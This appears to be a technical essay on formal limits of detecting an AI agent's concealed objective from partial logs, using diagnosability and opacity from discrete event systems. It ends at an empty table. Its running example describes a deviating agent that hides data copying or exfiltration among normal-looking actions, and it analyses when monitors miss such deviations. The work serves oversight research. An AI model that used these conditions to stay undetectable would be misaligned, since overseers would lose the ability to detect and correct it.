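# Formal limits on detecting a concealed agent objective from partial observations

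## How the agent and the overseer are modelled

A discrete event system is a mathematical model of something that changes state when an event occurs, such as a valve opening, a message arriving or a program writing a file. Control engineers developed the theory of these systems for machines and networks, and much of it deals with observers who see only some of the events. The theory therefore suits the oversight of an agent that may pursue a concealed objective while its overseer has only an incomplete record of its actions. The problem is to determine which records can show that the agent pursues that objective. Evaluators of AI models face the same problem, because they cannot distinguish behaviours that produce the same observations, as *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves.

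Diagnosability means, roughly, that the overseer eventually becomes certain of every deviation, and opacity means that it never becomes certain of any. Both properties use the same model of the agent and the same account of what the overseer sees.

### Where the two theories come from

*On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) traces diagnosability to two contacts with industry. In the summer of 1992 Feng Lin visited the car maker Ford, where engineers wanted to find faults in processes such as exhaust gas recirculation while the vehicle was running. Lin (1994), in *Diagnosability of discrete event systems and its applications*, introduced a concept of diagnosability with the car industry in mind. In 1992–93 Kasim Sinnamohideen of Johnson Controls, a maker of heating and ventilation equipment, spent a year with a research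 group at the University of Michigan. Both industries had few sensors, so a diagnostic program had to infer the fault from a model of the system. Sinnamohideen argued for coarse models with discrete transitions because the faults of interest were abrupt, such as a valve sticking or a pump failing on or off. Other methods handled the slow drift of a sensor. Likewise, the theory suits a concealed agent objective best when the objective changes which events can happen, and less well when it only makes some events a little more frequent.

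Opacity came from computer security about ten years later. An older notion of secrecy, non-interference, requires that no information flow from the secret part of a system to the public part. Bryans, Koutny and Ryan (2005), in *Modelling Opacity Using Petri Nets*, explain that this is often too strict. In an election, for example, an observer may learn that someone voted, but not how they voted. Opacity protects one chosen fact and tolerates other leaks. Lafortune and colleagues credit Laurent Mazaré with introducing it in 2004, in work on cryptographic protocols. *Formal Methods for Computer Security*, a page from Mazaré's laboratory, Verimag, describes the early results, including a proof that an algorithm can decide opacity when the intruder only listens. Lakhnech and Mazare (2005), in *Probabilistic Opacity for a Passive Adversary*, applied a version of the idea to a voting scheme. Control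 theorists took up opacity after Christoforos Hadjicostis visited a French research institute in 2006, and restated it in terms of secret states.

Research on fault diagnosis and research on security now share a formalism but have opposite aims. In fault diagnosis, the designer wants an observer to learn enough to detect faults, whereas in security the designer wants to keep an intruder from learning enough to infer a secret. An overseer looking for a concealed objective has the same aim as the diagnoser, but it faces an agent that benefits from anything that would hinder an intruder.

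### States, events and runs

Yin (2019), in *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*, writes the model as a finite automaton

G = (X, Σ, δ, X₀).

X is a finite set of states and Σ a finite set of events. The transition function δ maps a state and an event to the states that may follow, and is undefined if the event cannot happen in that state. X₀ is the set of states in which the system may start. A run is a finite sequence of events that the automaton allows from a starting state, and L(G) is the set of all runs.

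*Failure Diagnosis Using Discrete-Event Models* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1996) shows how to build such a model from a real machine, using a small heating system with a valve, a pump and a controller. Each component gets its own automaton. The valve can be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed. A joint model then combines the components. An event that two components share happens only when both are ready for it, while an event that belongs to one component needs only that component. Next, a table assigns sensor readings to every joint state, showing whether there is pressure at the pump and flow at the valve.

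The last step turns those readings into events. A command such as "open the valve" becomes an observable event that includes the readings taken after it. A failure remains an unobservable event, but if it changes a reading, an observable event for that change comes immediately after it.

The observer sees only the effects of the failure, and these depend on circumstances. While the pump is off, the sensors show no pressure and no flow, whether the valve is open, closed or stuck. Once the pump runs, they show pressure without flow if the valve is stuck closed, and both if it opened properly.

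Language-model agents, which call software tools to carry out a task, leave similar records. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a supervisor that follows the sequence of an agent's tool calls. The agent's reasoning steps guide its decisions but affect the outside world only through those calls. A change of purpose during the reasoning is therefore an unobservable event for an overseer who reads only the calls.

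It is less obvious that a *finite* automaton can represent such an agent. Tool calls carry arguments of unlimited variety, so a finite model has to group them into a limited number of kinds, which may discard details that matter. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) gives some evidence that finite models can still be useful. Its method extracts compact finite-state machines from recorded runs of language-model agents, and these machines help to predict an agent's next step and its failures. But a machine built only from records contains only recorded events, so the modeller has to add any concealed mode.

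### What enters the record

The overseer's view is a function from runs to records. In the simplest case it sees some events and misses the others. Σ then splits into a set Σₒ of observable events and a set Σᵤₒ of unobservable ones, and the observation map P, which this literature calls the natural projection, erases every unobservable event from a run. In symbols, with ε for the empty sequence:

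- P(ε) = ε
- P(sσ) = P(s)σ if σ belongs to Σₒ
- P(sσ) = P(s) if σ belongs to Σᵤₒ

If an agent reads, copies and writes, and the log has no entry for copying, the log contains "read, write".

Other maps remove detail from events instead of erasing them. *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (Yin, 2026) allows any function from runs to sequences of observation symbols. Bryans and colleagues suggest giving all encrypted messages the same label, so that the observer notices a message but not its content. An overseer who learns that an agent wrote a file, but not what the file contains, has this kind of map.

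Erasing an event also differs from leaving a blank in its place. Bollig's lecture notes (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, use a map under which every step leaves an entry, even if the entry is empty. In one example, a system shows the symbol p at every step, except that an error produces an empty entry. An observer who counts steps notices the gap and knows that the error has occurred. The natural projection, which remains the standard case, would remove the gap and leave an unbroken row of p's with or without the error. A log with an entry for every step can therefore reveal more than a list of only the visible symbols.

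### The standing assumptions

The theory assumes that the observer knows the automaton G and remembers everything it has seen, which Bollig calls perfect recall. The observer watches passively, without blocking actions or setting tests. These assumptions are still usual. *Existential Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems with State Observations* (2026), for example, assumes a passive intruder with full knowledge of the system.

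In security, it is pessimistic to assume that the adversary knows the model. Bryans and colleagues liken this assumption to Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, that a system's safety should not depend on the adversary's ignorance of how it works. The same assumption is optimistic for an overseer, because no overseer with the same record can be better placed than one who knows exactly how normal and deviating agents behave. If even this overseer cannot recognise a deviation with certainty, one who knows less cannot either. A guarantee of detection, however, depends on the model being accurate.

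Bollig distinguishes white-box models, which match the real system, from grey-box models, which deliberately leave some things open and so may include runs that never happen in reality. These extra runs can only make the overseer less certain. Missing runs are more dangerous, because if the model omits something a normal agent sometimes does, the overseer may become certain of a deviation that never happened. When no reliable model exists, which Bollig calls the black-box case, the overseer needs other methods.

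Yin's tutorial adds two conditions on the system. Every state must have at least one event leading out of it, so that the system never stops, and no cycle may consist entirely of unobservable events. Without these conditions, an agent could deviate and then halt, or continue forever without leaving an entry. The record would then stop growing, and a guarantee of eventual detection depends on new entries. An agent that finishes its task and goes quiet fits these conditions only if the modeller adds an idle event that the overseer can observe.

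### A running example

An example agent works on files. It starts in its normal mode, in state N0. Reading a file (event r) takes it to N1, and writing a result (event w) takes it back to N0. At N0, an unobservable event h can switch it to the concealed mode, which begins in state D0. No event returns it to the normal mode. The deviation is h, and the secret states are those whose names begin with D. The overseer always records r and w.

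The example has three versions, which differ in how the two modes behave. The letter c stands for copying data, and d stands for an action that only a deviating agent can take, such as sending data to an outside address.

| Version | Normal mode | Concealed mode, after h |
|---|---|---|
| A | N0 –r→ N1 –w→ N0 | D0 –r→ D1 –c→ D2 –w→ D0 |
| B | as in A, and also N1 –c→ N2 –w→ N0 | as in A |
| C | as in A | D0 –r→ D1 –w→ D0, and also D0 –d→ D0 |

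In version A the deviating agent copies data in every round and the normal agent never does. In version B the normal agent may also copy data, for example to make backups. In version C the deviating agent can behave exactly like the normal one indefinitely, and may never take the opportunity d.

All three versions meet the conditions on the system. Every state has an outgoing transition, and every cycle includes at least one event that the overseer records, even if c is not among them. Version C meets the second condition only if the overseer records d, because d returns the agent to D0 and could otherwise repeat indefinitely without being observed.

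### The state estimate

Given a record α, the overseer can work out which states the agent might be in. It takes every run that would have produced α and notes where each one ends. The resulting set is the state estimate:

E(α) = { x in X : some run s from a starting state ends in x, and P(s) = α }.

The definition includes runs that continue with unobservable events after the last entry in the record. That detail affects the result in version A.

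Suppose the record so far is the single entry r. If the overseer records c whenever it occurs, the record fits either r alone, which ends in N1, or h followed by r, which ends in D1. The estimate is {N1, D1}. If the overseer does not record c, the record also fits h, r, c, which ends in D2, because the agent may already have copied the data without leaving an entry. The estimate is then {N1, D1, D2}.

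Either way, the agent may be normal or deviating. If the overseer records c and the agent copies next, the estimate shrinks to {D2}. Only a deviating agent can be in D2, and no event leads back to a normal state, so every later estimate also contains only secret states. If the overseer does not record c, the next entry is w for both kinds of agent, and the estimate becomes {N0, D0}. It then alternates between {N1, D1, D2} and {N0, D0}. Both sets contain a normal state, so no record of reads and writes, however long, establishes the deviation.

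Later entries can also narrow the estimate of an earlier state. Suppose again that the overseer records c, and that the record is r followed directly by w. A deviating agent in version A cannot write before it has copied, so the agent must have been in N1 after the read. This revised estimate, which Yin's tutorial calls a delayed state estimate, narrows {N1, D1} to {N1}. The current estimate is still {N0, D0}, because h may have occurred just after the write.

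Perfect recall requires little of the overseer when the model is finite. The overseer need not store the whole record, because the old estimate and the new entry determine the new estimate. Yin shows that each update takes a number of steps polynomial in the size of the model. Working out all possible estimates in advance can take far more steps, because the observer automaton, whose states are those estimates, may have up to 2ⁿ states for a model with n states. Version A has five states, so the limit is 32, but only five estimates can occur when the overseer records c, and only two when it does not.

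Recording the right event does not always help. In version B with c recorded, the estimate is {N1, D1} after r, as before, but it becomes {N2, D2} after c and {N0, D0} after the next w. The entries that exposed the agent in version A now also fit an agent making backups. In version C, a single d reduces the estimate to {D0}. Until then the estimate alternates between {N0, D0} and {N1, D1}, and the model does not require the agent ever to produce d.

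## Stating a concealed objective as something that can be detected

The model of the agent contains states, events and runs, but no objectives. Someone therefore has to choose which part of the model represents a concealed objective before asking whether an overseer would detect it. The theory has a definition for each of four cases: the agent adopts the objective midway through its work, holds it from the start, shows it only in a pattern of actions, or has done nothing yet but intends to act later.

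### A hidden switch

The running example represents the objective by a single unobservable event, the switch h. Sampath and colleagues published the standard definition of diagnosability in 1995, and Lafortune and colleagues give a simpler form for a single event. Applied to h, it reads:

(∃n) (∀s in L(G) that contains h) (∀t with st in L(G) and |t| ≥ n) (∀ω in L(G) with P(ω) = P(st)): ω contains h.

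Here s is a run in which the agent has switched, t is what it does next, and ω is any run that would leave the same record. Once n further events have occurred, every run that fits the record includes the switch. In version A with c recorded, n = 2 is enough, because a deviating agent reads and then copies, and no normal run contains a copy.

The definition sets one bound n for the whole system, whereas *Event Concealment and Concealability Enforcement in Discrete Event Systems Under Partial Observation* (2022) lets the bound depend on the run. The difference does not matter for finite automata because, as Bollig notes, eventual detection in them implies detection within a uniform bound.

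Bollig proves that diagnosability holds exactly when there is an alarm that sounds within the permitted delay after every deviation and never sounds for a normal agent. A single overseer who has such an alarm can also clear normal agents with the same delay. In version A, for example, a write directly after a read shows that the agent was normal up to that read.

### A secret set of runs

Sometimes no single event marks the objective. Copying data once may be harmless, while copying in two successive rounds is not. The modeller can then mark whole runs as secret. Language-based opacity, as Balun and Osička (2023), in *Speed Me up if You Can*, define it, uses a set Lₛ of secret runs and a separate set Lₙₛ of non-secret runs. The system is opaque if

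(∀s in Lₛ) (∃t in Lₙₛ): P(s) = P(t).

Every secret run then has a non-secret counterpart with the same record. The counterpart's probability does not matter. For a hidden switch, Lₛ contains the runs with h and Lₙₛ contains the runs without it.

A run can belong to neither of the two sets. Suppose an overseer would intervene whenever an agent deletes its logs, whatever the reason. The modeller can leave runs with deletions out of Lₙₛ so that they do not count as cover for a secret run.

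The definition also rules out only knowledge that the secret occurred, so an observer may still learn that it did *not* occur. Bollig considers this one-sided opacity adequate for hiding access to a confidential file, but not for hiding someone's health status, where the absence of a condition is sensitive too. A stricter, two-sided opacity rules out both kinds of knowledge. Under one-sided opacity, an overseer may still be able to clear some normal agents.

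### Secret states, present and past

If a finite automaton can recognise the secret runs, the modeller can add states that keep track of them and label certain states secret. Yin points out that this conversion loses nothing. To track copying in successive rounds, for example, the states must record whether the previous round included a copy and whether the pattern has already occurred.

Current-state opacity requires that no state estimate E(α) consist entirely of secret states. In the running example, the D states already show whether h has occurred. Current-state opacity with respect to those states is therefore the same as language-based opacity with respect to the runs that contain h.

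If an agent can return to normal, a later entry in the record may reveal an earlier visit to a secret state that the observer could not detect at the time. *Secure Your Intention* (Yang and Yin, 2020) gives an example with events a, b and c. After the record a, b, c, the system may be in a secret state or a non-secret one. If another b follows, the observer knows that the system was in the secret state one step earlier. The system is current-state opaque, but it fails K-step opacity for K = 1. K-step opacity requires that the observer never become certain of a secret visit at any moment within the last K observations, and infinite-step opacity removes the limit on K. When the switch is permanent, as in the running example, neither adds anything to current-state opacity, because an overseer who knows that the agent was in a D state also knows that it is in one now.

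Yin distinguishes two readings of K-step opacity, one about particular moments and one about the whole trajectory. Suppose an agent copies secretly in either the first round or the second, and both choices leave the same record. The overseer knows that the agent copied, but not when. This system is opaque under the momentary reading but not under the trajectory reading. An overseer who wants to know whether the agent ever pursued the objective needs the trajectory reading.

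### An objective held from the start

If the agent has the objective from the beginning, the model has two possible starting states, N0 and D0, instead of the event h. Initial-state opacity requires every run from a secret starting state to have the same record as some run from a non-secret one.

An objective held from the start is easier to rule out than one the agent may adopt at any time. In version B with c recorded and h removed, an agent that starts in D0 copies in every round. One that starts in N0 may do the same, so the system is initial-state opaque. But an agent that writes once without copying must have started in N0, and without h it stays normal. The system is therefore opaque only in the one-sided sense. If h is included, the overseer can infer from the same write only that the agent was normal up to the preceding read.

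Balun and Masopust (2021), in *Comparing the Notions of Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems*, show that a problem stated using any one of these opacity notions can be transformed into one that uses any other. The modeller can therefore choose the notion that describes the objective most naturally, although transforming the problem may require a different automaton.

### An act still to come

An overseer may want a warning before the agent acts. Yang and Yin model the secret as an intention to visit a secret state in the future. In their example, a robot wants to reach a target without revealing its destination to an outsider. The shortest route takes three visible moves, and the first reveals the destination two steps before the robot arrives. A longer route begins with an invisible move. To the outsider, its next three moves look the same as those of a route that need not lead to the target,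 so the robot conceals its destination until it arrives.

Their name for this kind of concealment is pre-opacity, and they define two forms of it:

- *K-step instant pre-opacity*: after every record, and for every n ≥ K, some run that fits the record can continue for exactly n events and end in a non-secret state.
- *K-step trajectory pre-opacity*: after every record, and for every n ≥ K, some run that fits the record can continue for n events without being in a secret state at any point from the Kth event onwards.

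The instant form is weaker. It can hold when the observer is certain that a secret visit will happen but cannot say at which step.

The opposite aim is predictability, which requires that an observer can foresee every fault. In *On Epistemic Properties in Discrete-Event Systems*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2024) contrast it with diagnosability, where the observer determines the fault after it occurs rather than before.

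In version C, the secret is the transfer d itself, and d leads to a separate secret state from which the agent can carry on as before. The overseer records d, so it sees every transfer as it happens, but it can never predict one because a deviating agent can always read and write again instead. Version C is therefore 1-step pre-opaque in both forms.

The same holds for any agent that keeps an alternative open until the last moment. An observer can predict the act with certainty only when every run that fits the record leads to it. In this theory, "intention" therefore means that the act has become unavoidable, which is narrower than the ordinary meaning because a person can intend something and still change their mind.

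### Between diagnosable and opaque

A system that can deviate cannot be both diagnosable and opaque, but it can be neither. The table applies the two definitions to the hidden switch h.

| Version | Events in the record | Diagnosable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | r, w, c | yes, within 2 events | no |
| A | r, w | no | yes |
| B | r, w, c | no | yes |
| C | r, w, d | no | no |

Version C is not diagnosable because the agent can switch and then read and write forever, exactly as a normal agent does. It is also not opaque, because the run h, d leaves a record that no normal run can produce. A single way of deviating unnoticed rules out diagnosability, and a single revealing run rules out opacity. A deviating agent may therefore still be discovered in a system that is not diagnosable, and may go unnoticed in one that is not opaque.

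The deviating agent behaves identically in versions A and B. Only the normal agent's options differ, and that difference determines whether the overseer can recognise the deviation. Both properties concern the whole set of runs, so inspecting a single run cannot establish either. Zhao, Yin and Li (2022) therefore express diagnosability, predictability and opacity in HyperLTL, a logic whose formulas compare several runs, in *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*.

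Some of the literature nevertheless describes diagnosability as a special case of opacity. Ben Kalefa (2013), in *Opacity Of Discrete Event Systems*, and Balun and Osička attribute this result to Feng Lin. It depends on a distinction Lin drew in 2011 between strong and weak opacity. One set of runs is *strongly* opaque with respect to another if every run in it has the same record as some run in the other set, and *weakly* opaque if at least one run does. "Opaque" in the table means strongly opaque.

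A system is diagnosable exactly when, for some n, the runs in which at least n events have followed h share no record with the runs without h. This means that the first set of runs is not even weakly opaque. Lafortune and colleagues therefore call opacity a strong version of the lack of diagnosability. Version C is not diagnosable, because its deviating runs are weakly opaque however large n is, but they are not strongly opaque.

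Waiting forever may seem unrealistic for an agent with a concealed objective, so the modeller could require a deviating agent to produce d eventually. A plain finite automaton cannot express this requirement, because it allows every infinite run that its transitions permit. Bollig uses automata with an additional condition that excludes some infinite runs, and gives an example in which an error always becomes visible but may take arbitrarily long. With the added requirement, the overseer in Version C would likewise detect every deviation eventually, but could never set a deadline after which silence proved that the agent was normal.

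Even without that requirement, the overseer has a reason to keep watching in version C that is missing in version B. Bollig calls a property monitorable if, after every record, some continuation would settle whether the property holds. Whether the agent ever deviates is monitorable in version C, because a d may still appear, but not in version B, where no continuation can settle it.

### Objectives that leave the same record

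An objective is a reason for acting, but all these definitions identify it with an event, a state or a set of runs. Different reasons can produce the same acts, and no overseer can use the record to distinguish two objectives that allow the same observed runs.

Version B illustrates the objection. Suppose the overseer records every event except h, the change of objective. A deviating agent copies data to pass them on rather than to back them up, but the overseer's records would also fit a normal agent, so the deviation stays hidden however long the overseer watches.

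In version B, only a normal agent can write without copying. This difference can help clear a normal agent but can never expose a deviating one, because that would take a record that no normal agent could have produced. If the concealed mode also allowed a write without a copy, the record could no longer help clear normal agents either. The distinction marked by h would then have no effect on what the agent could do, and the model would look the same if h stood for a harmless change of plan.

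The theory covers only objectives that change behaviour somewhere in the model. This restriction is reasonable, since an overseer has little practical reason to look for an objective that would never change what an agent does. But the model may omit situations in which an objective would change behaviour. An agent might act normally in every situation the modeller included, but differently once it gains access to a tool the modeller left out. The model would then treat a dangerous objective and a harmless one as the same, and a proof of diagnosability would not reveal the omission.

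The reply also does not cover harm that occurs outside the model. In version B, a copy counts as the same event c whether it goes to a backup disk or to a competitor. If the destination matters, the modeller has to split c into two events, and the overseer needs a record that distinguishes them. If the copy goes to the backup disk in both the harmless and the harmful case, and the harm comes from someone misusing it months later, the agent's own runs may not differ in any way that could be recorded.

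Finally, the definitions depend only on which runs are possible, not on how often they occur. A normal agent in version B can copy in a hundred successive rounds, so a record of a hundred copies does not prove deviation. Such a record is still strong evidence of deviation if normal agents rarely make backups, but weighing that evidence requires a model with probabilities.

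## Testing whether every deviation is eventually detected

The definition of diagnosability covers infinitely many runs, too many to check one by one. But the model has only finitely many states, so an agent that stays hidden for long enough must return to a situation it has already been in. Tests of diagnosability therefore search for a loop that a deviating agent can repeat forever while its record still fits a normal agent. The tests differ mainly in how much they keep track of during the search, which determines how much computation they need.

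### The diagnoser

Sampath and colleagues published the first test in 1995, together with the definition. Lafortune and colleagues describe the test in two steps. The first step runs a two-state automaton alongside the model to record whether the deviation has occurred, so every state of the combined model is labeled "normal" or "deviated". The second step builds the observer automaton of this combined model. This observer is called the *diagnoser*, and each of its states is a state estimate in which every member has a label.

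In the running example, the letters N and D already serve as labels because h is permanent and leads to separate states. If h led back into the states a normal agent uses, the model would need explicit labels and could double in size.

A labelled estimate may be entirely normal, entirely deviated or mixed. A system can be diagnosable even if it has a cycle of mixed estimates. In version A with c recorded, the estimate alternates between {N0, D0} and {N1, D1}, both mixed, as long as the agent reads and writes without copying. The system is still diagnosable because the D0 that appears after each write can only stand for an agent that has just switched, so the overseer is only ever unsure about a new deviation.

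The test must therefore check whether a single deviating agent can stay within the mixed estimates. An *indeterminate cycle* is a cycle of mixed estimates that corresponds to two cycles in the model that produce the same record, one through normal states and one through deviated states. A system is diagnosable exactly when its diagnoser has no indeterminate cycle. Finding one requires consulting the model, unless the diagnoser also stores which states came before, as the later extended diagnoser does.

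Yin gives a more mechanical form of the check. The model and its observer automaton run side by side, and the system fails the check if the pair can enter a cycle in which the true state is deviated while the estimate still contains a normal state. In version A without c in the record, the true state can cycle through D0, D1 and D2 forever while the estimate always contains N0 or N1. With c in the record, no such cycle exists, because the first copy exposes the agent.

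The diagnoser, like any observer automaton, can be exponentially larger than the model. Just 20 labelled states can produce more than a million estimates.

### Pairing two runs

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2001), in *A polynomial algorithm for testing diagnosability of discrete-event systems*, proposed a test that does not need the diagnoser. Yoo and Lafortune arrived at the same idea independently. Looking back, Lafortune and colleagues find the result unsurprising, because it follows from what it means for diagnosability to fail. For the switch h, the negated definition reads:

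A system fails this test if no fixed number of events after a deviation is enough to guarantee its detection. This happens when, for every number n, the system can generate a sequence in which at least n events follow the deviation, and another sequence that contains no deviation but produces the same observations.

Since s and t form a single run, showing failure at a given n takes only two runs with the same record, a deviating run st and a normal run ω. A search can build both together, event by event, tracking only the current state of each. A model with k states has k² pairs of states but up to 2ᵏ estimates. This pairwise search does not work for opacity, which fails only if some secret run has a record that no normal run shares, and ruling out every normal run can take exponential time.

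The product of the two copies is the verifier, or twin plant. The test has four steps:

1. Make a normal copy of the model by deleting h and everything that an agent can reach only through h.
2. Pair this copy with the full model, with both in a starting state.
3. Let both copies take every recorded event together. Let either copy take an unrecorded event alone while the other waits.
4. Look for a cycle that the pair can enter after h, and in which the deviating copy moves at least once.

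In version A without c in the record, the pair is (N0, D0) just after h. Both copies read, which gives (N1, D1). The deviating one then copies data while the normal one waits, which gives (N1, D2). Both write, and the pair returns to (N0, D0). A deviating agent can repeat this round forever, and its log will always match that of an agent that only reads and writes.

If the overseer records c, the pairing again starts with (N0, D0) and (N1, D1), but it can't continue from there. The only possible next event is a write from N1 and a copy from D1, so the two have no recorded event in common. A normal run can match the first event after h but not the second, so the overseer knows of the deviation within two events.

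Version C fails the test because both copies can read, moving from (N0, D0) to (N1, D1), and then write, returning to (N0, D0). The normal copy has no match for event d, but this cycle does not contain d. Version B also fails, because both copies can cycle through (N0, D0), (N1, D1) and (N2, D2) indefinitely.

The cycle shows how an agent could stay hidden and which normal behaviour it would be mistaken for. In version A, the cycle includes an unrecorded step, the copy, and recording that step breaks the cycle. In versions B and C, the overseer already records every step, so an additional entry would help only if it revealed the switch h or finer detail about the events.

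*A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (Zhang, 2021) shows that the same pairing also tests predictability. Both copies now have to avoid the act the overseer wants to foresee. Prediction fails if one copy can perform the act next while the other, with the same record, can avoid it forever. In version C, one copy in D0 may be about to send data with d while the other, also in D0, keeps reading and writing.

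*Revisiting delayed strong detectability of discrete-event systems* (Zhang and Giua, 2019) works out the size of such a product and the time needed to build and search it. The product has at most |X|² states, each a pair of model states. If an event can lead from one state to several others, the time to build the product can grow with the fourth power of |X|, and the search for a cycle then takes time proportional to the product's size. Less computation is needed if each event leads from a given state to only one state. Each pair then has at most one successor for every recorded event and two for every unrecorded one, so a model with 20 states and 10 events has at most 400 pairs and 8,000 transitions.

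A polynomial in the number of states can still be very large, because the number of states multiplies when a model combines several components. Ten components with four states each can have about a million joint states, and about a trillion pairs of them. In *Diagnosability Testing with Satisfiability Algorithms*, Rintanen and Grastien turn the search for two matching runs into a satisfiability problem, which is the problem of determining whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Programs that solve such problems can often find an answer without listing every pair, and Rintanen and Grastien describe the resulting test as very efficient.

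### How long detection can take

The pairs also give a limit on the delay. Let M be the number of reachable pairs that consist of a normal state and a deviated state. Suppose that a deviating agent has taken k events since h and that its record still fits a normal run. Write down the pair just after h and the pair after each of those k events, which makes k + 1 pairs. If two of them were the same, the agent could repeat everything between them forever, and the system would not be diagnosable. In a diagnosable system they must all differ, so k + 1 ≤ M. An agent can therefore stay hidden for at most M − 1 events after h, and the bound n in the definition need never exceed

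M ≤ |X_N| · |X_D|,

where X_N is the set of normal states and X_D the set of deviated states. In version A with c recorded, the product on the right is 2 × 3 = 6, but only two such pairs are reachable, so M gives the exact delay. In general the exact delay is one more than the largest number of events that the deviating copy can take before the pairing breaks. A program can calculate it directly, because no cycle stands in the way.

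The delay before detection can be much longer than either the normal or the deviating routine, even in a model with only 12 states. In one such model, a normal agent repeats a seven-step routine. It may read or write at each of the first six steps but must read at the seventh. The agent can switch only at the start of a routine, and after switching it repeats a five-step routine of four reads and then a write. The overseer records every read and write. After the switch, the agent writes at every fifth event, while a normal agent would have to read at every seventh, so the record first conflicts with normal behavior at the 35th event.

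*Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025) proves that a system is diagnosable exactly when every deviation becomes certain within as many *observations* as the observer automaton has states. This limit is five for version A with c recorded. It can be exponentially larger than M, although for some models it is smaller. Counting observations is more practical than counting events, since an overseer can count log entries but not events that leave none. M is also a valid limit on the number of entries, because there can never be more entries than events.

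Both limits depend on the model being finite. Zhang and Giua point out that for labelled Petri nets, which can have infinitely many states, every deviation may eventually be detected without there being a single limit on the delay that holds for all of them.

Detecting a deviation quickly does not mean that the overseer can prevent harm. In version A, the entry that exposes the agent records the copying itself, so the agent already has the data by the time the overseer is certain. To stop the copying, the overseer would have to predict it or block it until it is approved.

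### Watching a running agent

Testing diagnosability is a one-off calculation on the model. Monitoring the agent is a separate task that requires only the current labelled estimate, not the full diagnoser or the verifier. Yin distinguishes three results: if every state in the estimate is deviated, the deviation has certainly occurred; if every state is normal, it certainly has not; and if the estimate contains both kinds of state, the overseer does not know whether it has occurred.

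In version A with c recorded, the alarm sounds at the first copy. No alarm could sound earlier without risking a false accusation, because until then a normal agent could have produced the same log. Monitoring is useful even when a system fails the test. In version C, for example, it catches the first transfer d.

The estimate can also use evidence from other diagnostic methods. Meera Sampath applied the theory at Xerox to faults in printer paper feeders, where some quantities varied continuously. Lafortune and colleagues recount that a separate method analysed those quantities, and its results entered the discrete model as a "virtual sensor" with a few possible values. An overseer could similarly add the output of a classifier that reads an agent's messages. The model would then have to allow for the classifier's mistakes, because otherwise a single wrong reading could make the overseer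 certain of something false.

### Agents that halt or loop without leaving a trace

The original tests assume that the system never stops and that it cannot run forever without producing an entry. If either assumption fails, a test can report that every deviation is eventually detected when some are not, or the reverse.

Missing a way of hiding is the more dangerous mistake. Take version A with c recorded, and add an unrecorded event u that a deviating agent can repeat in D0. The agent can now switch and then repeat u forever, so the system is no longer diagnosable. But a twin plant that follows only recorded events contains the same two pairs as before, (N0, D0) and (N1, D1), and no cycle, so the overseer would wrongly conclude that every deviation is eventually detected. Zhang attributes the original twin plant's dependence on the two assumptions to the fact that it synchronises recorded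 events and leaves out the others.

An algorithm can also make the opposite mistake and classify a diagnosable system as not diagnosable. In *A remark on diagnosability verification*, Zhang (2026) shows that an algorithm published by Moreira, Jesus and Basilio in 2011 does this. They had stated that their algorithm, which they also intended for several observers at once, needed neither assumption. Zhang's counterexample is a small automaton in which the deviation leads to a dead state, where no event can occur, while a normal run can repeat an unrecorded event forever. The system is diagnosable according to the definition, because no run continues after the deviation and so even n = 1 leaves nothing to check. In the product of the two copies, however, the normal copy can keep repeating the unrecorded event while the deviating copy stays in the dead state. The algorithm counts this as a cycle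 after the deviation and wrongly classifies the system as not diagnosable.

Moreira, Jesus and Basilio had suggested giving every dead state an unrecorded loop so that the system never stops. Zhang shows that this can make a diagnosable system undiagnosable, because a deviating agent can then continue forever without being recorded. Zhang also tries a loop labelled with the empty sequence, which does not count as an event. The system then remains diagnosable, but the algorithm still gives the wrong answer.

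Zhang is right about the definition, but it does not serve an overseer well here. An agent that switches and then halts has deviated undetected, and the system counts as diagnosable only because the definition ignores runs that end. Zhang mentions a stricter definition, from Qiu and Kumar (2006), under which the observer must also recognise the deviation if the run stops. Under that definition, adding unrecorded loops at dead states does not change whether the system is diagnosable. The stricter definition is the better choice for agents that finish a task and shut down.

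A more careful product, the *concurrent composition* that Zhang describes, removes both kinds of mistake. The two copies move together on recorded events that leave the same entry and separately on unrecorded events. Each step also shows which copy moved. The system is undiagnosable if and only if the deviating copy can perform the deviation and later enter a cycle in which that copy moves at least once.

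The proof needs neither of the two assumptions. If a deviating agent can stay hidden for any number of events, then in some run it stays hidden for more events than there are pairs. Some pair must occur twice in that run, with a move by the deviating copy in between, which forms the cycle. Conversely, if such a cycle exists, the agent can stay hidden for any number of events by repeating it.

Step 4 of the test above checks this condition. It catches the added event u in version A, because the deviating copy moves alone from (N0, D0) back to (N0, D0). It also excludes the cycle in Zhang's counterexample, where only the normal copy moves. Yin adds an equivalent condition to the twin-plant test for models with unobserved cycles. Zhang credits Cassez and Tripakis (2008) with the first polynomial test that needs neither assumption. The older methods are still widely used, and *Order-2 bygone-state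 opacity of labeled finite-state automata* (2026) again warns of their limits, so anyone who relies on existing software should check which product it builds.

To apply the stricter definition, the modeller can add an unrecorded loop at every dead state and then use the concurrent composition. If the log records when an agent shuts down, the loop should be a recorded event instead, which can change the result. Suppose a deviating agent in version A may stop just after a read, which a normal agent never does. With an unrecorded loop at D1, the pair (N1, D1) can repeat forever and the deviation stays hidden. If the shutdown is recorded, the normal copy has no matching event at N1, so the shutdown entry exposes the agent.

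## Testing whether a deviation can stay hidden

A system that fails the diagnosability test may still expose some deviations, as version C does, but if a system is opaque, an overseer can never prove a deviation from its log. The overseer then has to record something else or accept evidence that falls short of proof. Showing that a system is opaque requires accounting for every record it can produce, which for some models takes far longer than searching for two matching runs.

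### Searching the state estimates

The test for current-state opacity builds all the state estimates and inspects them:

1. Start with the estimate for the empty record. It contains the starting states and every state that the agent can reach from them through unrecorded events.
2. For each kind of entry that could come next, collect the states that the agent could reach by producing that entry, followed by any unrecorded events. If there are any, they form the next estimate.
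3. Repeat step 2 for every new estimate until no more appear.
4. If some estimate contains only secret states, the system is not opaque. The entries that lead to it form a record that exposes the agent.

The first three steps build the observer automaton. The table sorts the estimates that they produce for each version of the running example.

| Version | Events in the record | Estimates with a normal state | Estimates with only secret states | Shortest exposing record |
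|---|---|---|---|---|
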